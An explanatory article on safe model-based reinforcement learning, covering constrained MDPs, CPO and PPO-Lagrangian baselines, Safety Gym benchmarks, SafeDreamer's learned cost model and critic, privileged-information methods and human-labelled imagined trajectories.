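# Safe model-based reinforcement learning: using predicted cost and constraint violations to guide behaviour

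## Reinforcement learning under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm low. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions lead to, so it can reject a dangerous action without trying it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models as promising uses. Most of the experiments, though, involve simulated robots.

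Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a cluttered room to a marked spot without hitting anything. Its state s is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and speed and the positions of the obstacles. At each time step the robot takes an action a, such as turning or driving forward. This leads to a new state and a reward r, a number that is higher when the robot has moved closer to the goal. The robot's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network that maps a state to a probability for each possible action.

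Adding up the rewards of one attempt, or episode, gives the return. Most theory uses a discounted version, in which a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps off keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The value function V(s) is the discounted return that the robot can expect from state s if it goes on following its policy, so a spot with a clear run to the goal has a higher value than one behind a pillar. The policy's overall score is the expected return from the start:

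J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Nothing in that formula mentions the obstacles. If the shortest route to the goal goes through a vase, the policy with the highest J(π) goes through the vase. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. At every step the environment now returns a second number, the cost c, often 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Expected cost has the same form as expected return, C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], and the problem becomes

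maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

where b is the cost limit, chosen by a human. There can be several costs, each with a limit of its own. In tests, researchers usually drop the discounting and simply count the cost of a whole episode.

A designer who combines reward and safety into a single number by deducting something for each collision has to choose the size of the deduction, and cannot tell in advance which size will produce the wanted level of safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1 the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

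Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a fixed penalty does not ensure safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. They also expect a separate cost to transfer better between tasks, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Safety also tends to have a point at which it is good enough, which a limit captures but a penalty does not.

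Critics object that this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, just as people get reward functions wrong. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can also learn costs, and they conjecture that separating what the agent should do from what it shouldn't makes the learning easier. They may well be right, but the main objection remains, because the method puts no limit on harms that no cost function covers.

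### Averages, probabilities and single steps

C(π) is an average, so it doesn't show how cost varies between episodes. Suppose robot A brushes lightly against two chairs in every episode, at a cost of 1 each. Robot B incurs no cost in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 200 in the other. Both average 2 per episode, so a limit on expected cost allows both or neither, while other kinds of limit can allow one and exclude the other.

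| Kind of limit | Example | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | average of at most 25 | keeps it | keeps it |
| Probability of any violation | at most 5% of episodes | breaks it (100%) | keeps it (1%) |
| Cost of every single episode | never above 25 | keeps it | breaks it |
| Cost at every step | always 0 | breaks it | breaks it |

Which robot is safer depends on what the cost measures. B may be the better robot if a cost of 200 means 200 steps inside a marked zone on the floor, but hardly anyone would choose it if 200 means one crash into a person. A cost that is always 0 or 1 makes the comparison harder, because a graze and a crash get the same score.

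Wachi and colleagues set out seven such formulations and work out how they relate. A limit on the probability of a violation, known as a chance constraint, is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often put an expectation in its place. This works because of a simple inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.01, then at most one episode in a hundred can contain a violation. This limit is stricter than a 1 per cent chance constraint requires. Robot B meets that constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps could be as high as 200 × 0.01 = 2, so a designer who enforced the constraint through the expectation would reject it. At a limit of 25, the inequality gives no information, because a probability can never exceed 1.

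A looser substitute averages the probability of being safe over the steps of the episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this relaxation and notes that it is necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, a robot that is safe 99 per cent of the time can still spend ten steps of every thousand-step episode in danger, and so violate the constraint in every episode. More recently, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and flying robots, covers both a limit on expected cost and a requirement that the robot stay within a safe set for the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. A suitably chosen cost can make the first imply the second, but the two are not equivalent.

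### Harm while learning

All of these limits apply to a policy, but an agent goes through thousands of policies in training, so we also have to specify which ones must meet the limits. The final policy may meet them even if earlier ones did a lot of damage.

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping those earlier policies from doing damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, lists it as one of five problems. Two of the others, side effects and reward hacking, arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. A third, scalable oversight, arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. Safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift (coping with conditions unlike those of training) are problems even when the objective is right, because of what the agent has not yet learned.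 The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

This hardly matters in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. But Ray and colleagues expect training to move into the real world, because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate well. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test suite from the same paper, describes the aim as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the strictest requirement, that the constraints hold with probability 1 even during training. Work of that kind is intended for planetary rovers and medical treatment. Much of the field uses an easier measure. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many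 benchmark studies compare algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy.

### Two model-free methods and the model-based loop

A model-free method improves its policy directly from real experience, without learning to predict the next state. Much of the later work uses two such methods as baselines.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy along the way within the limit. It runs the current policy, records what happens, and estimates for each action how much more reward and cost it brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. From these estimates it predicts the return and cost of nearby policies. It then moves to the one with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is at most b and whose action probabilities stay close to the old ones. The permitted distance κ (a bound on the average Kullback–Leibler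 divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) is the "trust region". If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a step that only lowers cost. The theory bounds the damage from one update:

C(new policy) ≤ b + √(2κ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's actions instead of the old policy's. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε, while the highest possible discounted cost is 100 when c never exceeds 1. An ε of 0.08 therefore puts the bound above any cost the policy could incur. To leave a margin for this, Achiam and colleagues added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost in most of their experiments, which gave a model-free method a small element of prediction. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*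 (2026) still presents CPO's update among its foundations.

PPO-Lagrangian is a simpler method. It modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, to maximise J(π) − λ(C(π) − b). The weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In this family of methods, only the policy at convergence has any assurance of meeting the limit, because λ adjusts only after the agent's behaviour has changed. Achiam and colleagues saw this in their own Lagrangian baseline. Their four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply.

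The evidence that enforcing a limit during training must lower the final return is weaker than many researchers assume. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) modified PPO's objective so that training stays near the path a barrier method would take. A barrier method penalises a policy more steeply as it nears the limit. They report better performance and tighter enforcement than existing methods of the same type.

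A model-based method puts a learned predictor between experience and policy. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a typical version of the loop:

1. Act at random for a while and store what happens.
2. Run the current policy for an episode and add the results to the store.
3. Refit the model, here several neural networks that each predict the next state and reward, to everything in the store.
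4. Start from stored states and let the policy act inside the model for a few steps, ten in their experiments. These are imagined trajectories.
5. Improve the policy on the real and imagined steps together, then return to step 2.

The imagined trajectories are short because errors compound, each prediction being the input to the next.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), developed for robots that see through a camera, formulates the whole CMDP inside a learned world model. The agent maximises predicted return while keeping predicted cost at or below b. Whether the robot's actual cost also stays within that limit depends on how closely the model matches the world.

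The model-free learner has a more basic handicap, which is that its only evidence about danger is the cost it has received. Until the wheeled robot hits an obstacle, every action it has tried has received a cost of 0, so its estimates show no difference between steering toward a pillar and steering away, and no update can favour the safer turn. PPO and CPO, in their standard forms, also discard old experience after each update, so one collision is not enough to teach the robot to avoid obstacles. Ray and colleagues conclude that such methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, and they single out methods with a memory or a model as the interesting alternatives. Thomas and colleagues point to a further advantage of a model. An engineer often knows in advance which states count as accidents, and an agent that can predict where its actions lead can use that knowledge before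 its first accident. But the model also needs data, and the random actions taken at the start may not be safe.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and offers three robots. Point moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each can face three tasks: reach a series of goal positions, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of targets. Around the robot are things to avoid:

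- hazards, which are circles on the floor that it must not enter
- vases, which it must not touch or move
- pillars, which do not budge
- buttons other than the highlighted one
- gremlins, objects that move about on their own

Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. The lowest has no dangers, which leaves 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at random with every episode, so memorising a route does not help. By default, the cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

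Safety Gym does not prescribe a cost limit. Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, and this became the usual choice in later work. It allows unsafe contact in 2.5 per cent of steps, but does not correspond to any particular level of real harm.

Ray and colleagues proposed three measures, which Huang and colleagues also use for SafeDreamer. Episode return is the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode, averaged over several episodes. Episode cost is calculated the same way from costs. Cost rate is the sum of costs over all of training divided by the number of steps taken, and it is the only measure that reflects harm done during training. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a run that averages a cost of 25 per episode has a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for ten million steps, so a run that kept to the limit on average throughout could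 still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. They concede that cost rate does not distinguish steady costs from widely varying ones, and that a very long run can average out high costs early in training.

Their results contradicted the earlier case for CPO. Averaged over the 18 environments, CPO earned 78% of the return of unconstrained PPO but still had 59% of its excess cost over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess to 3%, but its return fell to 24%. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and the greater difficulty of the new environments. They also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that Achiam and colleagues used, which probably put CPO at a disadvantage.

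Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and enlarged Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* after the software linking the original to MuJoCo was no longer supported. The new suite adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant", tasks such as running in a circle between boundaries or moving fast under a speed constraint, multi-agent environments, and more realistic scenes for robots with only a camera. It also includes a library of 16 algorithms. Ji and colleagues warn that results from these simulations may not carry over to complex real applications.

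Their figures, again at a cost limit of 25, show how inconsistent the baselines are. On the easier constrained goal task with the Point robot, CPO earned 78 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward at 1.10 times the cost limit, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 47 per cent at 1.50 times the limit. With the Car robot, CPO's cost was 1.63 times the limit and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.39 times. Results also depend on the implementation. An older implementation of PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.77 times the limit on the same Point task, so a new method that beats one implementation may not beat another.

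Low cost alone is weak evidence of success in either suite. The robot starts each episode in a safe place and, as Huang and colleagues point out, could avoid cost by staying there. Something similar happened with the Doggo robot in Safety Gym, where PPO-Lagrangian almost kept to the cost limit but had an average return of 0.0.

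## How a learned model predicts future cost

A robot needs to predict future harm to keep its cost low while it moves. SafeDreamer makes this prediction from camera images. Huang and colleagues built it on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 learns a world model that predicts observations and rewards, and improves its policy on imagined trajectories. It does not account for cost, so SafeDreamer adds a cost model, which predicts immediate cost, and a cost critic, which estimates total future cost.

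### From a camera image to a predicted cost

In SafeDreamer's racing test, each camera image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, which makes 12,288 numbers. The world model handles an image in four steps:

1. It updates a recurrent state h, a vector that carries information from earlier images and actions: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). A pillar that has dropped out of view can still leave a trace here.
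2. From hₜ alone, a dynamics predictor guesses a short code for the image about to arrive. The guess is ẑₜ.
3. The encoder compresses the actual image, together with hₜ, into the actual code zₜ. This code has 48 variables, each with 48 possible values. The encoder gives every value a probability and draws a sample, so zₜ goes by the name of stochastic latent state.
4. Together hₜ and zₜ form the model state sₜ. From sₜ, separate decoders output a reconstruction of the image, a predicted reward and a predicted cost ĉₜ. The cost decoder is the cost model.

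The code can hold at most 48 × log₂48 ≈ 268 bits, while the raw image is 98,304 bits. The encoder therefore discards almost all of the image data, and a small obstacle may be lost.

During imagination there is no image, so the model skips the encoder and uses its prediction ẑ in place of z. It can repeat this for as many steps as it has actions. After 25 real frames, SafeDreamer's model generated the next 45 from the actions alone.

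Training uses stored sequences of 16 steps and minimises the sum, over all steps, of

0.1 · KL[z ‖ sg(ẑ)] + 0.5 · KL[sg(z) ‖ ẑ] − ln p(o | s) − ln p(r | s) − ln p(c | s)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's and the predictor's probabilities for the code. The stop-gradient operator sg marks the quantity that training holds fixed while adjusting the other.

- The first term moves the encoder toward codes that are easy to predict. Its weight is small, because a strong push would reward the encoder for dropping whatever is hard to predict. An obstacle that moves about on its own is presumably a detail of that kind.
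- The second term trains the recurrent state and the dynamics predictor to guess the next code.
- The third is small when the decoder can rebuild the image o from the model state.
- The last two are small when the model gives high probability to the reward and cost that the agent actually received.

The first two terms alone can be minimised by giving every image the same code, which makes prediction perfect but useless. The other three terms prevent this because a constant code contains no information about the image, the reward or the cost. As a further precaution, Hafner and colleagues switch off the two KL terms in DreamerV3 once they fall below a small threshold.

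### Cost beyond the present state

Suppose the robot is driving at full speed and is already too close to a pillar to stop in time. This state is irrecoverable because no action can prevent the collision, but its immediate cost is 0, so a model that predicts only immediate cost would treat it as harmless. Predicting future states helps if the collision falls within the planning horizon H, which is 15 steps in SafeDreamer. The robot repeats each action for four simulator steps, so the horizon covers about 60 of the 1,000 simulator steps in an episode.

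The cost critic, a network that learns a value function V(s) for cost instead of reward, estimates the cost beyond the planning horizon. Huang and colleagues found that a planner that used the true simulator but had no critic struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which they attribute to the missing critic. But that planner also sampled only 150 trajectories at a time, compared with SafeDreamer's 500, so the comparison is some evidence that the critic matters, but it isn't conclusive.

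SafeDreamer combines the cost model and the critic in the TD(λ) cost return (TD stands for temporal difference):

Cλ(sₜ) = ĉₜ + γ[(1 − λ) · V(sₜ₊₁) + λ · Cλ(sₜ₊₁)] for t < H

Cλ(s_H) = V(s_H)

This λ sets the balance between errors in the model's predictions and errors in the critic, and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier that shares its letter. At λ = 0, the return uses one predicted cost and then the critic's estimate of the rest, while at λ = 1 it adds up the predicted costs along the whole trajectory and uses the critic only at the end. SafeDreamer uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997.

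Take three imagined steps with predicted costs of 0, 0 and 1, the last being a collision, followed by a closing state s₄. Let the critic be only partly trained, with V(s₂) = 0.2, V(s₃) = 0.6 and V(s₄) = 0. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

- Cλ(s₄) = V(s₄) = 0
- Cλ(s₃) = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0) = 1
- Cλ(s₂) = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.977
- Cλ(s₁) = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.977) ≈ 0.935

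The first state has no cost of its own, but its cost return is 0.935. Training moves the critic's estimate V(s₁) toward this value, so the critic can later predict a high cost at s₁ even when the imagined trajectory ends there. With λ = 0, the return at s₁ would have been only 0.997 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2, and it would have taken several rounds of training for the collision's cost to be fully reflected in V(s₁).

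For the last imagined state, the formula uses the critic's value and ignores the cost model's prediction. If the trajectory had stopped at s₃, the collision state, the formula would have used V(s₃) = 0.6 instead of the cost model's prediction of 1, and the return at s₁ would have been about 0.58. A collision in the last imagined state therefore affects the return only to the extent that the critic has already learned to predict it.

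A high predicted cost return doesn't prove that a state is irrecoverable, because the critic estimates the cost of following the current policy. A better policy might still brake in time.

### Learning from rare violations

As a policy gets better at avoiding harm, it produces fewer examples of harm for the cost model to learn from. Huang and colleagues set SafeDreamer's cost limit at 2 in the camera tasks. A policy that just meets this limit takes two unsafe steps in every thousand, so a cost model that always predicted 0 would be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

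Predicting cost better would reduce the world model's total loss only slightly. If the cost is either 0 or 1, a model that ignores the image and gives every step a 0.2 per cent probability of cost has an average cost loss of only about 0.014. Learning to recognise danger perfectly would therefore reduce the loss by at most that amount per step. The figure is higher when older data in the store are included, because they contain more accidents, but the image loss adds up errors over thousands of pixels. *HarmonyDream* (2023), a study of the balance between the parts of a world model's loss, found that DreamerV3's reward loss could be two orders of magnitude smaller than its image loss. Like reward, cost is a single number per step, and it is usually a rarer signal, so its loss is probably also much smaller than the image loss.

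One remedy is to re-encode the critic's training targets. Cost returns are mostly near 0 and occasionally large, so a network that predicts a single number under a squared-error loss tends to settle on an average that fits neither case. SafeDreamer uses DreamerV3's encoding to address this. It first compresses each target with symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which leaves small values almost unchanged and shrinks large ones. It then divides a total weight of 1 between the two nearest points of a fixed grid, a "two-hot" encoding. The return of 0.935 in the example becomes ln 1.935 ≈ 0.66. If the grid points were 0, 1, 2 and so on, the target would be a weight of 0.34 on 0 and 0.66 on 1. The critic learns to output such weights as probabilities, and reversing the steps gives back 0.935. Because the network now predicts a distribution, it can represent that there will probably be no cost but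 possibly a long series of collisions. The size of a training update also no longer grows with the size of the target.

Another remedy is to give unsafe samples more weight in the cost model's loss. Huang and colleagues tried several weights on two navigation tasks and report that a higher weight may help to reduce cost, probably by offsetting the imbalance in the data. They advise tuning it for each environment. Extra weight also makes the model overestimate the probability of danger. If the true probability of a collision is p and unsafe samples count w times as much as safe ones, the best-fitting prediction is wp / (wp + 1 − p). With p = 1 per cent and w = 10, the model predicts about 9 per cent. This makes the model better at detecting danger, but designers can no longer treat its output as the actual probability of a collision.

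The predictions still contain errors. The cost model and critic may output small positive values even in a completely safe state. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for not setting the limit to 0, since a planner might then find no imagined trajectory that met it. For robots that receive a list of measurements rather than images, they calculate the cost from the predicted observation instead of using a learned cost model, and set the limit to 0.

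The basic design has changed little since. *Safe World Model for Joint Trajectory and Beamforming Design* (2026) uses a recurrent world model with a cost predictor and a cost critic to steer mobile base stations. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies that take language instructions, changes the cost model's output. Given the next eight actions, the model predicts a separate probability of contact for each. It learns from collision labels obtained by auditing contacts in the simulator.

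### Where the errors start

A cost estimate can be wrong because the cost model is poor or because the model state no longer contains the hazard. In the second case, improving the cost model or critic cannot help, because both receive only the model state. SafeDreamer's ablations, which remove or alter one component at a time, suggest that the second case occurs.

When Huang and colleagues removed the image-reconstruction loss on a navigation task, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. They had kept the cost loss, but it was not enough to produce a model state good enough for safety. On a harder version of the task, with more obstacles, larger stochastic latent states were associated with larger reductions in cost. Both results fit the idea that compression discards information about hazards. They aren't conclusive, since removing reconstruction also affects the prediction of future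 states, and the benefit of reweighting unsafe samples shows that the cost model also contributes errors.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested the representation more directly. A simulated ball had to roll through a maze with a randomly placed block, which was visible to the camera but absent from the ball's other measurements. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They then trained the same kind of classifier on three different codes to detect dangerous pushes, and set each classifier to miss about 2 per cent of them.

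| Code that the classifier receives | Scene pairs told apart | Safe pushes refused |
|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0% | 30% |
| World model trained with safety labels added to its loss | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels alone | 86% | 16% |

The ordinary world model had kept almost no information about the block, although it was clearly visible. Adding safety labels to the loss, as SafeDreamer does with cost, changed little. The same labels worked well in a separate encoder whose code had only 20 numbers, so neither the labels nor the size of the code was the problem. Most likely, the safety signal was too weak relative to the rest of the world model's loss.

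The result may not fully apply to SafeDreamer, because the world model of Mootz and colleagues does not reconstruct images. It resembles the version of SafeDreamer without the reconstruction loss, in which cost did not fall. Reconstruction seems to preserve information about hazards indirectly, by making the encoder keep some information about everything in the image. This protection is weak for a hazard that covers only a few pixels. The evidence also comes from only one maze and one world model.

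Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. A world model that predicts reward very well may therefore be unfit for predicting cost.

### Hazards the camera cannot show

A policy working from images can be nearly as safe as one with access to the true state if the hazard is visible and the model retains information about it, though some hazards never appear in images. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), an image-based policy stayed safe from 240 of 250 starting states in which safety was possible, compared with 246 for a policy with access to the true state.

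Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a real robot arm that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72°C, a temperature that an ordinary colour camera can hardly detect. The arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when its world model was trained on colour images only, but always lifted it when an infrared camera was added.

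They then used the infrared camera only in training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both those and the infrared images, and the arm now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the arm that had the infrared camera during the trials. The extra training had taught the model that lifting prevents overheating, but the colour images still did not show the pan's temperature.

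Privileged information is information that an agent has during training but not once it is deployed. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends its use to the whole system. The agent receives a 64 × 64 image, and during training the simulator also supplies facts the image may not show. For a flying robot, these include the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, the robot's velocity, acceleration and orientation, and its last three actions.

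PIGDreamer learns two world models side by side, one from images and one from the privileged information, and uses the latter in three ways:

- An additional encoder combines the image and the privileged information into an "oracle" state, and a loss term pulls the image-based state toward it.
- The reward and cost predictors receive privileged information as well.
- So do the reward critic and the cost critic, while the policy receives only the image-based state.

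During imagination, both models advance together for 15 steps, and the policy chooses every action from the image-based state. After training, only the image-based world model and the policy are used.

The asymmetry between policy and critics has a theory behind it. An agent that cannot see the true state can at best hold a belief b(s), a probability for each state it might be in. Huang, Wang and colleagues work out the best achievable value in each state separately and average over the belief. They prove that the result is never lower than the value calculated from the belief alone:

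Σ b(s) · max Q(s, a) ≥ max Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and each maximum is over actions. (This is the core of the proof.) From it they conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate future cost.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a pillar stands to the left or the right with equal probability, the robot cannot see which, and passing on the pillar's side incurs a cost of 1. The robot's expected cost is 0.5 whichever way it goes. The left-hand side of the inequality is 1 only because it uses the most costly action in each state. For a robot that tries to avoid cost, it would use the least costly action instead and equal 0, so the method would underestimate the danger.

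A better argument for privileged critics is that, when the policy is fixed, giving the critic the true state adds no bias and makes its task easier. For example, the policy "always pass on the left" has a cost of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the average over the belief is exactly 0.5. The critic must also receive what the policy has observed, because the policy's next actions depend on it. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) credits earlier work with showing that a critic that receives both gives unbiased updates. PIGDreamer's critics receive both.

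In tests, the privileged information improved reward much more than safety. These are the results on Guard, a benchmark with simulated walking robots:

| Task | SafeDreamer: reward | cost | PIGDreamer: reward | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, eight hazards | 2.54 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 0.92 |
| Ant, eight ghosts | 10.67 | 0.93 | 15.76 | 2.28 |
| Humanoid, eight hazards | 0.34 | 10.80 | 2.09 | 10.56 |
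| Average | 4.52 | 4.24 | 10.68 | 4.59 |

The average reward is 136 per cent higher, with most of the gain coming from the first task, and training takes 28 per cent longer. Average cost is slightly higher than SafeDreamer's. Another approach, which uses a policy with privileged information to teach one without it, did far worse, with an average reward of 1.08 and a cost of 11.87. A teacher with access to every hazard's location can act in ways that a student without that information cannot safely copy.

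PIGDreamer's results on Safety-Gymnasium are hard to reconcile. In a comparison with the teacher method, its cost is between about 0.9 and 2.0 on five tasks. In a comparison with model-free methods, its average cost on four tasks is 6.0, three times its limit of 2, and only the box-pushing task is within the limit. Its cost on the button task is 2.0 in the first comparison and 12.5 in the second. The model-free methods have average costs of 25 to 39, but their limit is 25, so the second comparison is weak evidence about which method is better at keeping to a limit.

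In an ablation, Huang, Wang and colleagues removed the loss that pulls the image-based state toward the oracle state but kept the privileged critics, and most of the improvement disappeared. Better cost estimates during training gave limited help to a policy whose own state lacked the relevant information. On the button task, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. An agent with direct access to the privileged information did not improve there either, so missing information was probably not what limited PIGDreamer.

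## How a system learns about danger without causing accidents

The cost models described so far learn from violations that some agent has already committed. If the data contain no violations, more data of the same kind will not help, and information about what is dangerous must come from another source.

Careful data collection can also hide danger. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* that people recording a robot often stop it just before a collision. The robot may then be unable to recover from the last recorded state without outside help, even though that state's recorded cost is 0.

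Xue and colleagues tested the effect of deleting all unsafe data from recordings of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained six offline methods, which learn from recordings without acting in the environment, on the remaining data and counted a policy as safe if its cost was at most 10 per episode. No method was safe on more than three tasks. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, was safe on none, although every action it imitated had been harmless when recorded. Small errors in imitation probably led the robot into states that the recordings did not cover.

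Researchers have tried at least four ways to supply the missing information:

| Source of knowledge | What goes in | What comes out | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who judge imagined behaviour | Recordings and human labels | A reward model that covers danger | The imagined images and the labels |
| Past accidents, then real practice | Recordings with violations, and new trials | A policy adapted to new conditions | The old cost labels, and the assumption that a few more accidents are acceptable |
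| A written rule | Safe recordings and a description of the constraint | Code that calculates cost | The rule, the code and the sensors it uses |
| A vision-language model | Recorded camera images | A safety score for each state | The model's judgement and the camera's view |

### People judge imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed that people should judge accidents that happen only inside a world model. Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

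1. Record behaviour in the real environment and train a world model on it.
2. Generate imagined trajectories, have a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and train several networks to predict the labels. Each label corresponds to a fixed reward, with the lowest for unsafe steps.
3. Let a planner choose real actions according to the predicted reward.

Danger is part of the reward here, not a separate cost.

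A person can label only a limited number of trajectories, so ReQueST searches for informative ones. It adjusts an imagined trajectory τ to maximise

J(τ) + k · ln p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the world model and k determines how realistic it must be. J measures how useful the labels would be, in one of four ways:

- disagreement between the networks, which reveals steps that they cannot yet classify
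- high predicted reward, which reveals bad behaviour that the networks rate as good
- low predicted reward, which adds unsafe examples
- distance from the trajectories that already have labels

In one test, an agent had to cross a square without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner farthest from the trap and rarely came near it. ReQueST nevertheless learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and the trained agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned from labels on real trajectories recognised no unsafe states and failed 75 per cent of the time.

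This test strongly favoured ReQueST. A state was just a pair of coordinates, queries could place the agent anywhere in the square, and a program that knew where the trap was took the place of the person. In a racing game with camera images, ReQueST did best when its queries had to follow the world model's predictions. Reddy and colleagues also collected the recordings using random actions, which they concede may lead to unsafe states. They argue that one world model can serve many tasks, which spreads the harm of collecting the data over all of them.

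In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the random actions with those of people who already knew how to move safely. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena that had apples to collect and an open edge to avoid. Contractors spent another ten hours labelling 700 short imagined clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it came too close to the edge.

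Training the ReQueST agent involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a model-free agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. But the model-free agent collected all three apples, while ReQueST collected two on average.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new labels. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The agent could learn to avoid falls without an example of one because the safe recordings showed the edge and the contractors marked being close to it as bad. This works only if the danger is visible before the accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates the safe state from the accident.

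The method also depends on the quality of the imagined clips. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a neutral 0 if a clip was too blurred to follow, so a hazard hidden by the blur would count as harmless. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual environment, which they admit would not be possible in a real-world task. The count of training falls does not include any accidents in those runs.

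### Recorded accidents, then real practice

An agent can learn from recordings of past accidents. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) combines such recordings with a world model like SafeDreamer's, then lets the agent practise in the environment where it will work.

In the offline stage, the policy learns to imitate recorded actions, but gives each one a weight:

w = (1 − u) · exp(β₁Aʳ) + u · exp(−β₂Aᶜ)

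Here u is the estimated probability that the policy will violate the constraint at some point after the current state. Aʳ and Aᶜ are how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average behaviour, and β₁ and β₂ are both 10. An action with Aʳ = 0.1 and Aᶜ = 0.2 has a weight of about 2.5 where u is 0.1, but only 0.4 where u is 0.9. The policy therefore favours rewarding actions in safe states and low-cost actions in dangerous ones.

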